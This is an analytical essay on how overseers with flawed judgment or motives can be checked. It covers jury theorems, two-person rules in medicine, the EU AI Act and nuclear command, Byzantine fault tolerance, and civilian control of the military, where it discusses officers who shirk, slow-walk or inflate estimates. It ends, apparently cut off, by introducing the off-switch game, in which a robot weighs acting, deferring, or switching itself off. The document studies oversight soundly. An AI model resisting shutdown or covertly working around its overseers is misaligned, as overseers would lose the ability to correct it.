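In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, which concerns a group choosing between a right and a wrong option by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right and that their mistakes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. If each voter is right more than half the time, larger groups are more likely to choose correctly, and a very large group is almost certain to, but if each is right less than half the time, larger groups are less likely to choose correctly.

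Suppose three reviewers vote on each dose and each is right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

With five reviewers the figure is 94.2 percent.

Now suppose one of the three always votes wrong. The majority is right only when both of the others are right, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time. The hospital would do better with a single honest reviewer, who is right 80 percent of the time. Even a panel of four honest reviewers and one saboteur is right only 81.9 percent of the time, barely better than one honest reviewer alone.

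Vendors don't usually pay people to be wrong about everything, though. A reviewer bribed to approve every dose is right about all the sound ones. If she replaces an honest member of the panel of three, the share of faulty doses that get through rises from 10.4 to 36 percent, but the share of sound doses wrongly blocked falls from 10.4 to 4 percent. When one dose in ten is faulty, the panel's overall accuracy rises from 89.6 to 92.8 percent, so a hospital that judged the panel by its share of correct decisions would think it had improved.

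The independence assumption is hard to meet even for honest panels. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that it fails when jurors all rely on one body of evidence, as they arguably do in every courtroom. The same problem arises when reviewers all read the same chart. Suppose the chart misleads all of them on one dose in ten, and they err independently on the other doses, with each still right 80 percent of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 86.9 percent of the time, and no panel, however large, can exceed 90 percent.

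In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. At the hospital, for instance, reviewers get better by taking the same course and discussing difficult cases together, but this also makes them more likely to make the same mistakes.

They may also copy a respected chair. Suppose each member of a large panel would be right 80 percent of the time alone, but follows the chair on 40 percent of doses. When the chair is wrong, each member votes correctly only 0.6 × 80 = 48 percent of the time, so the majority will usually be wrong too. A vendor could therefore usually swing the vote by bribing only the chair.

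### Two reviewers who can each block

Under a two-person rule, an action needs the consent of two people, so either can block it. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faulty doses and wrongly block 10 percent of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of faulty doses, so only those get through. Both will approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of sound doses, so wrongful blocks rise from 10 to 19 percent. The table compares this rule with a single reviewer and with a majority of three.

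| Who decides | Faulty doses missed | Sound doses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One honest reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| One reviewer who approves everything | 100% | 0% |
| Two honest reviewers, either can block | 4% | 19% |
| Two, one of whom approves everything | 20% | 10% |
| Two, one of whom blocks everything | 0% | 100% |
| Two who collude to approve everything | 100% | 0% |
| Three honest reviewers, majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
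| Three, one of whom approves everything | 36% | 1% |
| Three, one of whom blocks everything | 4% | 19% |

The honest pair catches more faulty doses partly because it objects more often. A single reviewer with these error rates has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1. If she lowered her criterion for objecting until she wrongly blocked 19 percent of sound doses, as the pair does, she would catch 89 percent of the faulty ones alone. The second reviewer's judgment accounts for the rest of the improvement, from 89 to 96 percent.

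The rule works well against one bribed approver, because the pair then does exactly as well as its honest member would alone. It gives no protection if both collude. It also gives a lot of power to any approver who wants to obstruct. For example, one paid by a rival vendor could stop a competitor's doses from ever reaching a patient.

A third reviewer who settles disagreements would take that power away. This gives the same results as a majority vote of three and adds only modest work, because two honest reviewers disagree on only about a fifth of doses when one dose in ten is faulty. But a tie-breaker can also overrule an honest block. With one bribed approver among the three, the hospital would miss 36 percent of faults, compared with 20 percent under the two-person rule. A hospital that fears bribery more than obstruction should therefore let each reviewer keep the veto.

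Corruption, like error, may or may not be independent. Suppose 5 percent of reviewers are corrupt and approve everything, while the rest independently miss 20 percent of faults. A single reviewer then misses 24 percent on average. A pair misses 5.8 percent if its members' corruption is independent. If a vendor that bribes one member always bribes the other too, 5 percent of pairs are wholly corrupt and the average rises to 8.8 percent.

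The hospital can reduce this risk by choosing the pairs itself. If two of its twenty reviewers are corrupt and reviewers pick their own partners, those two can work together and control a tenth of the doses. If the hospital draws pairs at random each day, the chance that any given pair consists of those two is 1 in 190. But random pairing does little about honest mistakes. The hospital would do better against those by pairing people with different training, or by having one of them work from the original laboratory report instead of the vendor's screen.

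### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. *Recital 17*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, describes such identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. One example is searching indexed internet pictures for a face caught on CCTV. The European Commission does not count a camera at a stadium gate that picks out banned fans, because fans have to step in front of it to get in.

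The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so lawmakers can remove the second check where an error would do the most harm. They must pass or rely on a law to do so, and the Act restricts police use of these systems in other ways, for example by requiring prior authorisation for live identification in public places.

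Laux complained that the draft Act did not explain why two people were better than one. He suggested that the rule made sense as a protection against bad incentives, but argued that lawmakers should have required a third person if they had wanted better judgment. He took this argument from the political theorist Jon Elster, who held that two people are almost always too few to gain much knowledge by pooling their judgments.

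The argument is correct about voting. If two people are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they are both right 64 percent of the time, both wrong 4 percent and disagree 32 percent. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, they are right 64 + 16 = 80 percent of the time, the same as one person.

Article 14(5) doesn't require a coin toss, though, because nobody may act on a match if the two people disagree. With the error rates in the table, two people would confirm only 4 percent of false matches, but they would also reject 19 percent of true ones. That is an improvement in judgment if a false match does more harm than a missed one. *Recital 73* of the final Act bases the rule on the significant consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned. So requiring two people can be a sensible response to distrust of competence, as long as they don't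 make the same mistakes.

The word "separately" should stop the second person from copying the first, but both will usually be comparing the same two photographs. If half of each person's errors come from blurred pictures that mislead them both, the pair will confirm about 11 percent of false matches instead of 4 percent.

*Recital 73* is much less convincing as a response to distrust of motives. It allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It also says that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications. A manager who wants a particular man identified can pressure two subordinates almost as easily as one, and the log will show nothing unusual. Laux is right that requiring two people can protect against one bad motive, but lawmakers mainly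 worried about corruption would have said more about who the two people work for.

### Always and never

According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. A safeguard against unauthorised use can also stop an authorised one, just as a second dose reviewer prevents some bleeds and delays some good treatment. People who guard nuclear weapons therefore cannot solve their problem just by making it easy to refuse.

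The early safeguards on the "never" side could be very weak. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described an allied aircraft in Germany that stood ready with operational nuclear weapons, guarded by a single 18-year-old American sentry. When the physicist Harold Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

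The American two-person rule now requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task and have passed the reliability screening described earlier. The Department of Defense also requires each to be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized actions", which covers failures of both competence and intent. A second person who knew nothing about the weapon might deter a thief, but would not notice an honest technician connecting the wrong cable.

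Hardware can also enforce the rule. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of missile silos where two crew members had to turn separate launch keys within a short time of each other. The keys were too far apart for one person to reach both, so a lone officer could not launch the missile even if his partner was asleep or too frightened to object.

Two officers could still collude, so US missile crews also need a launch code from outside, which they receive only once the president has authorised a launch. Some variants that Lewis and Tertrais describe in nuclear-armed countries also make collusion harder. In one, a separate authority verifies each step and reports up its own chain of command. In another, the launchers and the warheads are under different chains of command. A commander who can intimidate both members of his own crew may have no power over someone in the other chain.

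Engineers apply similar reasoning to the weapon itself. A modern American nuclear weapon typically contains two safety switches, called stronglinks, each of which opens only in response to a specific pattern of electrical pulses. The two patterns are different so that a flaw that opens one switch should leave the other closed. Two identical switches might both fail for the same reason, just as two reviewers might both be misled by the same chart.

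An important limit of the two-person rule is that it gives no one a veto over the American president. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to do so. The rule divides the ability, which makes it more likely that a launch has been properly authorized. They propose that Congress try to require the president, when time permits, to consult at least the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, none of whom would have a veto. Consultation could help a president who has misunderstood the situation, but it would do little to stop one who understood it and had bad motives, since he could hear their advice and still give the order.

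A veto would protect better against bad motives, but it could prevent a legitimate response to an attack. Lewis and Tertrais offer some reassurance about the "always" side, as they found no evidence that potential adversaries regard countries that decide collectively as less credible.

### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he examined how efforts to improve nuclear security can increase the risks they are supposed to reduce.

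*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains and simulates Sagan's three mechanisms. The first is common-mode error, in which a single fault makes everything fail. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but every extra engine also adds a risk of a fire that destroys the whole aircraft. Similarly, every extra guard in a guard force adds a risk that one of them works for the attackers. The second mechanism is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer.

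In the simulation, infiltrators could make a growing guard force less secure, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation can show how these mechanisms might interact, but it isn't independent evidence that they do. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers' capacity to supervise guards stayed the same while the number of guards grew, and the results depend largely on this assumption.

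How much guards shirk also matters a great deal. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, compared this with models in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent or 5 percent of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack, assuming guards are otherwise independent.

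| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the second model more plausible than Sagan's, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. But he says that no public data establish how strong these effects are. In a panel discussion recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats.

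Bunn adds reasons why more guards might be worse, covering both kinds of failure. If a site gets more guards on duty by making the existing ones work longer hours, they will be tired. If it hires in a hurry, it may do weaker background checks and let in someone disloyal. On the other hand, a larger force may stand and fight because it expects to win, while a smaller one might run away. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be.

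Two honest dose reviewers would have to shirk severely to cancel the benefit of working as a pair. Each could miss almost 45 percent of faults, and together they would still miss no more than one diligent reviewer who missed 20 percent. The pair is much more fragile if one member is corrupt, which is when the hospital most needs the two-person rule. If the honest member has relaxed and now misses 40 percent of faults, so does the pair, and that is twice as many as a diligent reviewer working alone would miss.

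Adding guards can reduce the insider threat if the site uses them to check one another, but increase it if each guard can do harm alone. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Bunn and Sagan later wrote together, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Suppose each guard has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. If every guard has a key that opens the vault, the chance that at least one key-holder is disloyal is 5 percent with one guard and about 40 percent with ten. If the vault opens only when two guards turn their keys together, the chance that both guards in any given pair are disloyal is 0.25 percent. Bunn points out that a small force may not have enough people for such a rule.

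### Machines that crash and machines that lie

The number of machines a computer system needs to survive the failure of some of them depends on how they fail. A machine with a crash fault stops, while one with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different messages to different machines.

Suppose several machines keep copies of the hospital's log and must agree on each entry, even if up to f of them crash. This typically requires 2f + 1 machines, so surviving two crashes requires five. The remaining three can safely continue because any two groups of three out of the five share at least one machine, which can prevent the groups from accepting contradictory entries.

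Machines that send false messages are harder to deal with. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, when the commander or any of the lieutenants might be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes it impossible to guarantee both that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who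 received an order to retreat has to retreat. A disloyal commander can therefore send one to attack and the other to retreat.

A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about, retreating if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, the commander's true order is still the majority for the other two. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three orders and make the same decision. In general, surviving f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 participants, so two traitors require seven and three require ten.

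This result assumes that every message arrives unaltered and that its recipient knows who sent it and can tell when a message is missing. The comparison with crashes is not quite fair, because the 2f + 1 figure applies to networks in which a slow machine can look like a crashed one. A network that can reliably detect missing messages needs fewer than 2f + 1 machines to survive crashes.

Lamport and colleagues also show that the problem is solvable with any number of traitors if the generals can send signed messages that nobody can forge. A lieutenant can then prove which order he received by showing it to the others. The equivalent at the hospital is a shared log with signed entries, which would be cheaper than hiring more reviewers. The log stops a reviewer from telling the pharmacist that she blocked a dose and telling the ward that she approved it.

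The numbers don't transfer well to people. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general follows the procedure correctly, but loyal reviewers make mistakes. Under that assumption, a group of four can tolerate one faulty member. But if four honest reviewers are each wrong 20 percent of the time, at least two of them will be wrong about the same dose 18 percent of the time, even if their mistakes are independent.

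Overseers can also agree and be wrong. Lamport and colleagues want to stop a few traitors from causing the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, but they don't try to define a bad plan. They reason that a few traitors can change the result of a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad. That may be reasonable for a battle, but a full dose of blood thinner is bad for a man with failing kidneys even if his reviewers are evenly divided. If the reviewers all rely on a misleading chart, they may all agree on a dose that kills him.

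An engineer also chooses f in advance, whereas the number of corrupt reviewers depends partly on how much a vendor is willing to pay. A vendor that knows the hospital can withstand two corrupt reviewers has a reason to bribe a third. But any reviewer the vendor approaches might report the bribe, so the risk grows with each one. If each reviewer independently has a 30 percent chance of reporting it, a vendor that needs one reviewer has a 70 percent chance of avoiding a report, and a vendor that needs three has a 34 percent chance.

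## Why soldiers obey civilian leaders who may be wrong

The safeguards described so far try to make an overseer more skilled or more honest, or to limit the damage if she is neither. In civilian control of the military, the overseers are elected leaders and the ministers they appoint, and the principal is the public. These overseers often know less than the people they oversee. A president who has never commanded a platoon can overrule a general with thirty years of experience, and the general must obey even if he is sure she is wrong.

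The officers also have the weapons. Some rulers protect themselves from their own generals by making the army worse at fighting. Democracies want an army that is both capable and obedient, and scholars disagree about how to get one.

### Autonomy or supervision

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic answer, which he called "objective control". Civilians leave military matters such as training and tactics to the officers, and the officers stay out of politics. Huntington expected officers with their own profession to have little wish to compete with civilians for power. He contrasted objective control with "subjective control", in which a civilian group secures the army's loyalty by making the army more like itself. He feared that civilians who meddled in tactics would do harm, but he did not doubt their right to give orders.

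Objective control therefore handles an overseer's incompetence by keeping her out of decisions she would get wrong. Critics doubt that anyone can separate those decisions from the rest. The historian Eliot Cohen argued that civilian leaders who intruded into military operations had often improved them. The political scientist Peter Feaver holds that new weapons and doctrines have blurred the old division of expertise. Feaver (2015) writes in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* that civilian leaders decide for themselves which matters to delegate, and that a decision in one case does not bind them in the next.

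Feaver's own theory, set out in *Armed Servants* (2003), explains obedience through supervision. It compares civilians and officers to an employer and an employee whom the employer cannot watch all day. (Feaver calls the civilians the "principal", a word this report keeps for the public.) Civilians first choose how closely to monitor the officers. The officers then choose whether to "work" or "shirk", and civilians choose whether to punish any shirking they detect.

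In this sense, officers work when they do what civilians want in the way civilians want it, and shirk when they follow their own preferences instead. Shirking therefore has little to do with laziness. A general who labours eighteen hours a day to win a battle the president told him not to fight is shirking. So is one who exaggerates the cost of a mission he dislikes, leaks a plan to a newspaper, or carries out an order so slowly that it lapses. A general may do any of these things because he sincerely believes he is saving lives.

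An officer who thinks only about consequences will shirk if getting his way is worth more to him than the punishment he expects. Suppose a general gains 10 units from getting his way and loses 100 if he is punished. If civilians detect 40 percent of shirking and punish half of what they detect, his expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20, so he works. If he is so popular that civilians dare to punish only a fifth of what they detect, his expected punishment falls to 8, and he shirks. Civilians would then have to detect more than half of all shirking to deter him, and if they would never punish him, monitoring could not deter him at all.

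Monitoring also takes civilians' time and can slow the army down, so civilians have reason to watch closely only when they expect officers to disagree with them. Huntington would rely on professional pride in those cases. Feaver allows that officers may have such pride, but he models what happens if it isn't enough.

### The argument for a right to be wrong

Feaver's best-known phrase is that civilians "have the right to be wrong". Krebs and Ralston (2021), in *More Deferential but Also More Political*, explain that civilian leaders have this right because they are accountable to the people. Officers have a duty to advise, but may not substitute their own judgment for the civilians'.

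Voters can remove a president who starts a foolish war but not a general, so a general who overrides the president takes the decision away from the person they can hold responsible for it. Accountability is much weaker in practice, because some presidents cannot run again, some operations stay secret, and the foreigners who die in a war have no vote. But a general is no more accountable than the president in any of these respects, so it is still better for the president to decide.

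The argument also assumes that military expertise does not settle whether to use force. A general may estimate very accurately that 500 people will die taking a town. Whether the town is worth 500 lives depends on what the country values and how much risk it will accept, and his training gives him no special authority on either. The argument is weaker if the president is wrong about the facts. If she orders the attack because she believes, against all the evidence, that only 50 people will die, the general knows better than she does.

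If officers obey only the orders they agree with, the president controls them only when they would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose they disagree with her about ten orders in a hundred and are right about seven of them. Refusing all ten would prevent seven bad decisions and block three good ones, which looks like an improvement. Defenders of civilian control can accept that arithmetic because they worry more that officers with a veto could go on to demand a larger budget, then a different foreign policy, and eventually a different president.

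Giving civilian leaders the right to be wrong therefore means tolerating their fairly frequent failures of competence to guard against rare but disastrous failures of intent among officers. The argument for this right is stronger the more likely officers are to abuse a veto. That danger is obvious in a country with a history of coups, but in the United States, where Feaver finds no significant coup attempt since 1783, the argument depends more on the risk that civilians gradually lose control of the military.

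### Advice, resignation and delay

The president's right to be wrong is easier to defend if her generals have told her the truth. Feaver discusses a proposal by James Golby, who asks officers to give candid expert advice before the decision and to include options beyond those they would like to carry out. Feaver adds that civilians should listen to unwelcome advice and not misrepresent it in public. He also asks what officers should do when civilians seem to want advice trimmed to suit them, and expects only pragmatic answers. This leaves a serious gap, because a president who dismisses everyone who brings bad news has partly chosen her own ignorance, like the reviewer who leaves the lab results unopened, yet officers must still obey her.

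Advice can also be a form of shirking. Suppose a general believes a mission needs 50,000 troops but tells the president it needs 200,000, so she cancels the mission. A general who honestly overestimated the need would have given her the same figure, so she can't tell from the estimate whether he misjudged the mission or wanted to prevent it. She could ask a second service for an estimate, but that won't help much if both services dislike the mission.

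Some writers, including Donald Snider and James Dubik, would let officers resign in protest over a lawful order that violates their sense of professional duty. Golby looked for real cases that met Snider's and Dubik's criteria and could not identify any plausible ones. He also feared that encouraging officers to resign would destroy the civilian trust that frank advice depends on. He seems right about threats to resign, because a popular general could use one as a veto. The objection is weaker against a general who leaves quietly, since the president can appoint someone else to carry out the order, though the replacement may be less scrupulous.

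Slow-walking an order, or deliberately delaying it, is harder to justify than openly refusing it, because it conceals the disagreement. A president who knows that a general has refused can argue with him, replace him or reconsider. If the general pretends to be waiting for equipment, she can do none of these things. The best argument for delay is that it might give a rash leader time to calm down, but a general can gain time honestly by asking her to confirm the order in writing.

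### Where the right stops

Soldiers need not obey every order. The Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, presumes that orders are lawful. The free-speech organisation FIRE points out that this presumption does not cover a "patently illegal order", and the standard example is an order to commit a crime. Troops learn in training that "following orders" is no defence for illegal acts (Michigan Public, 2025). In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 Vietnamese civilians at My Lai, although he said he was following his captain's orders.

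A soldier may not disobey an otherwise lawful order because he thinks it foolish or because it conflicts with his conscience or personal philosophy. If he refuses an order he believes is illegal, and a military judge later finds it lawful, he can be punished. But if he obeys an order that turns out to be illegal, he usually has a defence unless he knew it was illegal or any person of ordinary sense would have known. This gives soldiers a strong reason to obey when they are unsure whether an order is lawful.

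This roughly matches the distinction between poor judgment and abuse, because leaders usually mean harm when they order obvious crimes but not when they give unwise orders. But an order's legality depends mainly on what it requires, not on why the leader gave it, so the match fails in two cases.

| | Lawful order | Patently illegal order |
|---|---|---|
| Leader who is mistaken | Obey: attack a town at a needless cost in lives | Refuse: shell a hospital that the leader takes for a barracks |
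| Leader who means harm | Obey: move a unit out of a state to spite its governor | Refuse: shoot peaceful protesters |

The mistaken leader in the right-hand column causes little difficulty, because the soldier can see that the building is a hospital and can refuse to fire without deciding whether she is malicious or mistaken. A malicious leader who stays within the law is a harder problem.

### Lawful orders with bad motives

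The Manual rules out some of these orders by requiring that orders relate to military duty, so a colonel cannot order a private to paint the colonel's holiday home. But a president can nearly always find a military reason for moving a unit, even if her aim is to punish a governor, and the general receiving the order has no reliable way to learn her motive.

If officers could refuse orders whenever they suspected malice, those who already distrusted the president would often refuse. The usual solution is to leave questions of motive to courts, legislators and voters, while officers carry out their orders.

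The dispute over the Pentagon's ban on transgender troops shows how this works. The Pentagon issued the policy in February 2025 under an executive order from President Donald Trump. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, at first sided with the government. Its majority thought the Pentagon had offered ample justification, including medical-fitness rules and data on troops who could not deploy, and that the trial judge had overridden military judgment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court hands Trump win in lawsuit over transgender military ban*. On 1 June 2026, the same court's decision in *Talbott v. United States of America* went against the government. The majority found that unconstitutional animus, or hostility towards a group, had driven the policy, according to Raw Story's *Court blocks Pete Hegseth servicemember ban that is 'soaked in animus'*.

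Judges could therefore examine motive without asking any soldier to do so, but they took sixteen months to reach that ruling. Even then, the ban stayed in effect because the Supreme Court had allowed enforcement while the case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon policy illegally banned transgender troops from military, appeals court rules* (2026). On 17 November 2026, the appeals court stopped the Pentagon from forcing out several transgender troops, according to ABC News' *Divided appeals court blocks Pentagon from expelling several transgender troops* (2026). Such a slow remedy may be tolerable when a court can later reinstate someone, but it would be useless against a malicious order to start a war.

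Courts face the same problem as civilians. In a June dissent that Rep. Larson's office quotes, Judge Justin Walker wrote that judges "have neither the expertise nor the authority" to decide whom the military may exclude. A judge who cannot assess the military's reasons may miss a pretext if she accepts them, but may be substituting her own untrained judgment if she rejects them.

### Officers who mistake disagreement for illegality

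An officer who hates an order may persuade himself that it is illegal. Signal detection theory helps explain why the law lets soldiers refuse only orders that are "patently", or obviously, illegal. A soldier deciding whether to refuse an order is in much the same position as a reviewer deciding whether to block a dose, and the word "patently" sets a strict criterion for refusal.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 orders are illegal, and that soldiers are very good at recognising them, with a sensitivity (d′) of 4. If they refuse any order that seems doubtful, they might refuse 95 of the illegal orders, but also 1 percent of the lawful ones, which is 999. Only about 9 percent of their refusals would be justified. If they refuse only orders that are obviously illegal, they might refuse 61 of the illegal orders and just 10 lawful ones. About 86 percent of their refusals would then be justified,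 but they would obey 34 more illegal orders than if they refused every doubtful one.

With these invented figures, the strict standard is better unless obeying an illegal order does more than about 29 times as much harm as refusing a lawful one. Obeying an order to fire on a crowd could easily do that much harm, while obeying an order to falsify a minor report probably would not, so a soldier should need less certainty to refuse the order to fire. The law comes close to this result without adjusting its standard, because the gravest crimes are usually the most obvious.

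Military lawyers are very important to this system because their advice can reduce both kinds of error, by helping soldiers tell illegal orders from lawful ones they dislike. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the senior legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was leaving nearly a year before the end of his term. He gave personal reasons, but several other senior military leaders and lawyers had already left.

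### The dispute over unlawful orders

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence services, released a 90-second video urging troops to refuse illegal orders. They did not name any particular order. Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called it sedition. A grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, but Hegseth had another way to punish one of them, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, because Kelly is a retired Navy captain and retired officers remain subject to military law.

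Hegseth censured Kelly on 5 January 2026 and began a process that could reduce Kelly's retirement rank and pay. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026) lists the statements Hegseth objected to. Besides the video, they included Kelly's criticism of National Guard deployments in American cities, of strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs, and of military leaders for surrounding themselves with "yes men".

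Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the punishment. He ruled that Pentagon officials had violated Kelly's right to free speech, according to PBS's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon from punishing Sen. Kelly*. The government had relied on limits that courts allow on serving troops' speech. Leon answered that no court had extended those limits to retired troops, "much less" to one who oversees the military as a member of Congress, according to Democracy Docket's *‘Horsefeathers!’*.

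Leon's last point matters for civilian control because Kelly is a civilian overseer of the military. The constitution divides control of the military between the president and Congress, and Hegseth, who serves the president, tried to punish a member of Congress. If he had succeeded, retired officers in Congress would have been less free to criticise the Pentagon than colleagues who had never served, although the retired officers are often better able to judge it.

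The government appealed. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026) reported that at the 7 May hearing, two of the three judges seemed likely to side with Kelly and the third appeared sympathetic to the government. The government's lawyer argued that Kelly's other statements showed he meant to undermine obedience. According to NTD's *Appeals Court Appears Likely to Reject Hegseth’s Claim Against Sen. Kelly*, the lawyer also said the court owed deference to Hegseth's finding on this point. Such deference would give an official great power to decide the motives of someone who had criticised the leadership of that official's department.

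The two sides disagreed about whether Kelly had encouraged troops to refuse lawful orders. Neither side's case depended on whether soldiers must obey patently illegal ones. A general reminder about illegal orders could encourage soldiers to refuse lawful ones even if it states the law correctly, because it could make them more willing to refuse without making them better at recognising illegality. It could also correct a soldier who wrongly believed that he had to obey every order. There is no good evidence on which effect was larger. Leon's ruling protected Kelly's speech but did not decide when a serving soldier may refuse an order.

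The argument has continued outside the courts. On 12 November 2026, Trump again demanded to know whether the six would face charges, according to Raw Story's *Fuming Trump resurrects demand for 'Seditious Six' Dem lawmakers to be charged* (2026). Eight days later, Elissa Slotkin, a senator from Michigan and one of the six, wrote in *It's been 1-year since we made a 90-second video* (2026) that the lawmakers stood behind what they had said.

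### Whom the public wants in charge

Civilian control is supposed to serve voters, but many of them don't accept civilian leaders' right to be wrong. In a survey from 1998 and 1999, about 44 percent of American civilians thought senior officers should have the final say on using force. Only about 8 percent of the officers surveyed agreed.

In June 2019 the political scientists Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport asked more specific questions of 1,921 Americans, recruited online to match the population on characteristics such as age and education. Nearly 40 percent said the president should approve a mission that senior officers supported, even if he thought it was not worthwhile. Just over half said he should reject a mission that senior officers opposed, even if he thought it was worthwhile. About 45 percent wanted him to follow officers' advice on how to use forces on the battlefield,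 even if he disagreed.

The answers differed sharply by party. The table also includes a question from a 2013 survey, which the researchers repeated.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| President should approve a mission officers support, even if he disagrees (2019) | 46.5% | 30.3% |
| President should reject a mission officers oppose, even if he disagrees (2019) | 58.0% | 40.3% |
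| In war, president should basically follow the generals' advice (2013) | 9% | 34% |
| Same question (2019) | 28% | 11% |

Republicans were more willing to let generals decide in 2013, when Barack Obama was president, and Democrats were more willing in 2019, when Donald Trump was. In 2019, people who greatly distrusted the military were more likely to want the president to follow its advice than people who greatly trusted it. Krebs and his colleagues concluded that many Democrats hoped the generals would restrain a president they distrusted even more. This is a strong reason not to let officers refuse lawful orders because they suspect malice. If officers judge motives as voters do, which officers were willing to obey would depend on who was president.

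The follow-up complicates that explanation. In June 2021 Krebs and Ralston surveyed 913 Americans and found that only 43 percent thought civilians should have the final say on using force, down from 53 percent in the 1998–99 survey. They had expected Republicans to welcome public criticism of civilian leaders by the military with Joe Biden in office, but 72 percent of Republicans opposed it, compared with just under 64 percent of Democrats. Krebs and Ralston suggest that Republicans had come to see senior generals as political opponents. So people may care whether the officers share their politics as well as who is president.

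Public opinion affects how well civilian supervision works. In Feaver's model, officers obey partly because civilians can punish them, and punishing a general does a president more political harm if the public trusts the general more than the president. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly challenging his policy in the Korean War, but the decision badly damaged Truman politically, and a weaker president might not have dared to make it.

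In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) looked back on his early work on civilian control and judged that he had been "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". He still accepted that civilians have a right to be wrong, but said that thirty years of experience had shown how much it strains military professionalism. He now wants scholars to concentrate on strengthening the norms that build trust between officers and civilians. The numerical example above suggests why norms matter. If the popular general felt that disobedience was dishonourable, and this reduced the value of getting his way from 10 units to 5, an expected punishment of 8 would be enough to make him obey.

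## When an AI system should defer to its overseer

An AI system defers to its overseer when it accepts the overseer's decision even though its own estimate differs. Soldiers obey civilian leaders, who have a right to be wrong, and may refuse only orders that are obviously illegal. The designers of an AI system have to decide how far it should treat its overseer the same way. Researchers have studied deference mainly with mathematical models, which handle an overseer who makes mistakes much better than one who means harm.

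### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot considering an action. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the action would help her, and she knows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this uncertainty with a standard device from game theory, in which "Nature" draws the action's value at random and only the human learns the result.

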